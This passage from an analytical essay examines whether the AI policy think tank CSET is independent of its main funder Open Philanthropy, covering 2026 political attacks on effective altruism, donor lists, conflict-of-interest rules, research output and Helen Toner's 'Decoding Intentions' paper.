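In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for slower development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism by name. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks said groups linked to the movement formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose demands for regulation could hold the United States back. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious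 rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

A memo by a Trump political adviser outside the government also circulated in the White House that month. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo also described the family ties that Bordelon had reported in 2023, calling them "The Anthropic knot". It said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped build the movement's network, though he says he is not an effective altruist. Neither Scribner's account of the attacks nor eNCA's later survey of them, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), mentions CSET.

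The officials of 2026 wanted almost the opposite of what the critics of 2023 had sought. Raji and Venkatasubramanian favoured stricter rules on the AI systems already in use, and feared that talk of extinction would let companies avoid those rules. Michael and Sacks opposed tougher regulation, and the administration argued that the safety movement's outlook would put the country behind China. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpreted the attacks as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before it could lead to legislation. Their reading is plausible because Sacks's complaint was about regulation.

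Many of the 2023 critics thought the movement protected the leading AI companies from competition and from immediate rules, whereas the administration thought it threatened to hold back American AI. Cruz had combined parts of both positions in 2024, using the complaint that established companies would benefit to argue against regulation in general. In the letter that cited Bordelon, he dismissed "algorithmic discrimination" as an alarmist phrase, although bias was among the harms that Raji, one of Bordelon's main sources, wanted Congress to address.

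AI companies and their executives were also spending heavily on politics. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, from donors including OpenAI, Anthropic and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That is well above the total Open Philanthropy is known to have given CSET since 2019. Election spending and research grants work differently, but anyone worried about private money in AI policy has reason to look at both.

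The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch effective altruism, answered the Pentagon in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He wrote that the movement's supporters had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and that the movement had warned early that AI might not do what people wanted. This is a fair reply to the charge that effective altruists do not care about people, but it does not address the older question of how much influence a wealthy donor should have over policy.

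Critics on the left were still concerned with wealth and power. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Some people worried about AI's dangers have also turned against the movement. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) objected that it is too willing to let AI take charge of the future and too entangled with AI companies to stop the industry. Bordelon's sources had also disliked its closeness to the companies, but they thought it took the dangers of future AI too seriously.

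## CSET's claim of independence

CSET tells its critics that donors do not decide what it studies or concludes. Tessa Baker, its spokesperson and a founding staff member, acknowledged in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor, but said that CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research projects and recommendations, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

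Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, had gone further in 2021, when CSET announced new funding from Open Philanthropy. He said that such funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". If he was right, the grants made CSET more independent, because its staff did not have to fit their work around a series of small contracts.

Research on other think tanks gives Murdick some support. In *Think Tank Funding in America*, a 2025 Quincy Institute panel discussion, Estefanía Terán Valdez presented a survey of 297 think tanks in 95 countries. She argued that how a think tank is funded affects its freedom more than who funds it, and that short project grants often limit what researchers can study. But she warned that heavy reliance on one donor can pull research towards that donor's priorities. CSET had the long-term funding she favoured,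 but it also relied heavily on one donor.

### Three kinds of influence and CSET's rules

A funder can influence a think tank by dictating its findings, by choosing which people and subjects to pay for, or by becoming so important to the budget that staff avoid displeasing it. Benoît Pelopidas, who studies nuclear policy in Paris, described similar effects on the same panel. He and a colleague had traced the funding of 45 leading think tanks on nuclear weapons and interviewed staff and funders. They found that direct censorship was very rare but self-censorship was widespread. They also found that funders' expectations led think tanks to hire people who already agreed with the funders, so money could influence what a think tank published even when its analysts were sincere. Funders in that field include defence companies and foreign governments, so self-censorship may be less common at CSET.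 But a think tank that truthfully denies censorship can still be open to the other two kinds of influence.

CSET's rules mostly guard against anyone dictating its findings. In its funding policy, CSET says its research agenda comes from questions put by "policymakers and other leaders" and from gaps that its staff identify. Staff must tell their managers about outside obligations, relationships and interests that may overlap with their work. CSET keeps these disclosures in an internal register and reviews them twice a year and whenever a new project starts. If there is a conflict, it can add a disclosure to the report or take the person off the project.

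These rules are sensible, but the register is internal, so outsiders cannot check it, and it covers the interests of staff, not donors. A CSET researcher with shares in Anthropic would have to declare them, but the published policy has no equivalent rule for reports about Anthropic when a major donor has a stake in it, as Moskovitz did until 2025.

The phrase "other leaders" is also vague. In CSET's 2024 annual report, Murdick wrote that the center had broadened its network beyond US officials to include more industry leaders and philanthropists. Under the policy, a donor could be one of the leaders whose questions help set the agenda.

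Open Philanthropy paid CSET at least once to work on a specific subject, the study of dual-use bioscience research. Unless CSET proposed that study itself, Baker's word "complete" was slightly too strong. The rest of the foundation's money was not tied to a named project, so Murdick's description of it was largely accurate.

CSET also says that it does not advocate for policies, although its publications may assess which actions would promote security. But its staff sometimes take sides. In 2025 three CSET analysts wrote in The Hill that Congress would "effectively shoot itself in the foot" by imposing a moratorium on state regulation of AI, and CSET (2026) reprinted the passage in its annual report. An opinion article under the analysts' own names is different from lobbying by CSET, but most readers would call it advocacy.

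Internal rules cannot stop a funder from choosing people it agrees with, and Open Philanthropy had chosen to back Matheny before CSET opened. Rules also cannot remove the need for renewed funding. CSET needed other donors to rely less on Open Philanthropy, and it promised in its annual report to diversify its funding the following year (CSET, 2023).

### The donor list

In that 2023 report, CSET listed Open Philanthropy alone in a band of $100 million or more. The Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation were in the next band, from $1 million to $6 million. If the list was cumulative, all the other donors together had given between about $5 million and $22 million. Open Philanthropy's known grants total $105.25 million, which would be between 82% and 96% of the money from listed donors. In Terán Valdez's survey, only a fifth of think tanks relied on one donor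 for 80% or more of their funding.

CSET's current list is less informative. The top band now starts at $10 million, although Open Philanthropy, the only donor in it, gave more than ten times that. The next band runs from $1 million to just under $10 million. By the same calculation, Open Philanthropy gave between 61% and 93% of the total. The range is wider because CSET has more donors and the bands are broader.

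The list also omits dates and purposes, so a reader cannot tell whether a donor gave once in 2019 or gives every year, or whether a gift paid for a particular report. Dates would help readers judge CSET's dependence on a donor, because a donor has much more leverage over a think tank that hopes for another grant than over one that has spent the money and expects no more. The Hewlett Foundation publishes the amount, date and 12-month term of its 2024 grant to CSET, so CSET could presumably publish the same details for at least some of its donors.

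No technology company was on the 2023 list, but several are on the current one:

| Band | Companies and industry bodies |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 to $9,999,999 | Google.org |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | Frontier Model Forum AI Safety Fund |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | Apple, Google Research, Leidos, Microsoft, Scale AI |
| $2,500 to $14,999 | Domino Data Lab, Forterra, Nvidia |

Google.org is Google's philanthropic arm, and the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body set up by leading AI developers. These donors make CSET less dependent on one foundation, but they have a more direct commercial interest in its research than the foundation does. Nvidia sells the chips whose export CSET studies. Leidos and Scale AI sell to the US military, and military use of AI is one of CSET's main subjects.

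Most of these sums are small. Nvidia's gift of less than $15,000 is unlikely to buy much influence over a think tank that had 63 full-time staff in 2023. Google.org is a more serious concern because it was one of the two largest donors of 2025. If CSET now worries about whether any donor will renew its funding, Google.org is an obvious candidate.

Companies can also pay to join CSET Forum, whose listed benefits include early access to reports, private briefings and dinners with CSET's executive director. Members have no say over research, but they have regular contact with the people who write about their industries. CSET added an advisory board in October 2025, and one of its six founding members, Joel Meyer, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, according to CSET. Another, Alan Estevez, oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden and now advises companies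 on them. These arrangements, as well as Open Philanthropy's old grants, are relevant to concerns about outside influence on CSET today.

### What CSET has published

CSET's publications are a better test of its independence than its rules. Some promote the view that Open Philanthropy hoped officials would adopt, that AI accidents are a serious danger. Helen Toner's biography at CSET links to a series of papers explaining AI safety, which had reached its fifth instalment by June 2024, and to a policy brief on how malfunctions do more harm as machine learning spreads. CSET also funds technical research through a grant programme that Toner used to direct. The grants have paid for work on securing AI against attackers and on making general-purpose systems operate as intended, subjects close to Open Philanthropy's interest in AI safety.

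Other work deals with harms that AI already causes, as Baker had pointed out to Politico. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase of CSET proposed a framework for defining, tracking and classifying such harms. CSET said that nobody yet understood the type and scale of these harms well enough to design regulation around them. It had also published research on automated disinformation in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT came out.

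The research on computing power is stronger evidence of independence, because it challenged a belief that CSET's own former staff had taken into the White House and that lay behind Buchanan's case for chip controls. *AI and Compute* reported that growth in the computing power used for AI was slowing. CSET then surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that talented people were the main resource. Murdick wrote in the 2023 report that policy discussion of computing power and AI governance could "drift toward groupthink". The research shows CSET's willingness to disagree whether or not the forecast of a slowdown was right.

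CSET researchers have also differed in what they emphasise about the chip controls themselves. In 2024 some of them doubted the controls' long-run value in an article for *Foreign Affairs*. In November 2025 Hanna Dohmen of CSET told CNBC that China's chipmaking still lagged significantly because of the limits on manufacturing equipment. Both views could be right, since controls can slow a country for years and still fail in the end. But a think tank under orders to defend the policy would probably not have let its staff publish the sceptical article.

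A systematic count of CSET's subjects and positions would be better evidence than a handful of examples, but CSET's own highlights give a rough idea. The four reports it featured for 2023 covered US investment in Chinese AI companies, technology firms' part in the war in Ukraine, AI harms, and the AI that the American and Chinese militaries buy. Its four most widely read pieces of 2024 were about how language models work, a US Army corps's use of AI, Chinese views of AI in warfare, and Huawei's AI chips. None of the eight appears to be mainly about catastrophic risk. The lists reflect what CSET chose to feature and what readers chose to read, so they may understate its safety work. Even so, one would expect more on catastrophic risk from an organisation built to spread a single donor's main worry.

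CSET's attention to China raises a different problem, because some of this work could encourage the pursuit of technological superiority, which Open Philanthropy feared would make AI more dangerous. In 2025 CSET held a symposium called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. Its researchers also published several reports arguing that China was aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence, and CSET said that China's varied approach could threaten American leadership in AI. Officials who already equated security with being ahead would find much to agree with in this work.

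Some of the China research is more reassuring. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) describes significant technological obstacles to Beijing's plans for military AI. On balance, CSET's China work probably strengthens the sense of rivalry, if only because there is so much of it. As with the chip controls, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy closely controls CSET.

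### Helen Toner and *Decoding Intentions*

Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst, is the clearest personal link between CSET and the foundation. Between working at Open Philanthropy and CSET, she lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. She joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, while working at CSET (OpenAI, 2021).

In October 2023 Helen Toner and her CSET colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. It focuses on costly signals, which are statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it backed down. A company's public commitment to test its models is stronger evidence than a mere request for trust, which risks nothing, because breaking the commitment would be embarrassing.

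Murdick told Axios (2023) that the paper was mainly about governments. But it also included a case study of AI companies, in which Toner and her co-authors wrote that the release of ChatGPT had led competitors to speed up or get around their internal safety reviews. They thought this looked like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. They gave Anthropic credit for delaying its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product.

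Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded Toner in an email, saying the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Futurism, which cited The New York Times. Altman then set board members against one another to try to remove her, according to a New Yorker account summarised in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. In November the board dismissed Altman. He returned within days after staff threatened to leave, and Toner resigned. The paper was only part of the dispute, since Toner later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, Fortune (2024) reported.

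Toner's seat on OpenAI's board was an obvious conflict of interest. CSET's current rules allow it to remove a researcher from a project over such a conflict, but Toner stayed on this one. If the seat had biased the paper, the paper would probably have favored OpenAI, and Altman plainly thought it did not.

The donor had a less obvious conflict of interest. Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of CSET's work, had invested in Anthropic, and the paper compared Anthropic favourably with a rival. Nothing suggests that he or Open Philanthropy influenced the comparison, and the foundation also had ties to OpenAI. A shared outlook is a more likely explanation than pressure, since someone who had worked for Open Philanthropy and worried about rushed AI releases would probably have admired Anthropic's caution without prompting. Readers still had good reason to want to know about the investment,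 which a register of staff interests would not have captured.

Murdick told Axios that CSET researchers "don't have an ideology" when they start a piece. In the same interview he said he was concerned that people who wanted to maximise profit from AI "definitely have an edge now". Many people with no link to effective altruism would agree, but his view is a judgement about what matters as well as a finding from data. CSET can reasonably claim that it follows evidence, but not that its staff have no shared assumptions about which risks deserve attention.

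Toner has had more say over CSET's research since becoming its head. In her letter for the 2025 annual report, she set out four priorities: the American and Chinese technology sectors, the responsible use of AI in national security, a data project on scientific progress, and an expanded focus on the security and governance of the most advanced AI.

The expanded work on advanced AI is the priority closest to Open Philanthropy's concerns, yet Toner announced it after a year in which CSET did not list the foundation as a donor. CSET may have hoped for another grant, but Toner's own interests and the rapid progress of AI are a simpler explanation. If Open Philanthropy influenced this choice, it probably did so years earlier, by funding an organisation that someone with Toner's interests could come to lead.
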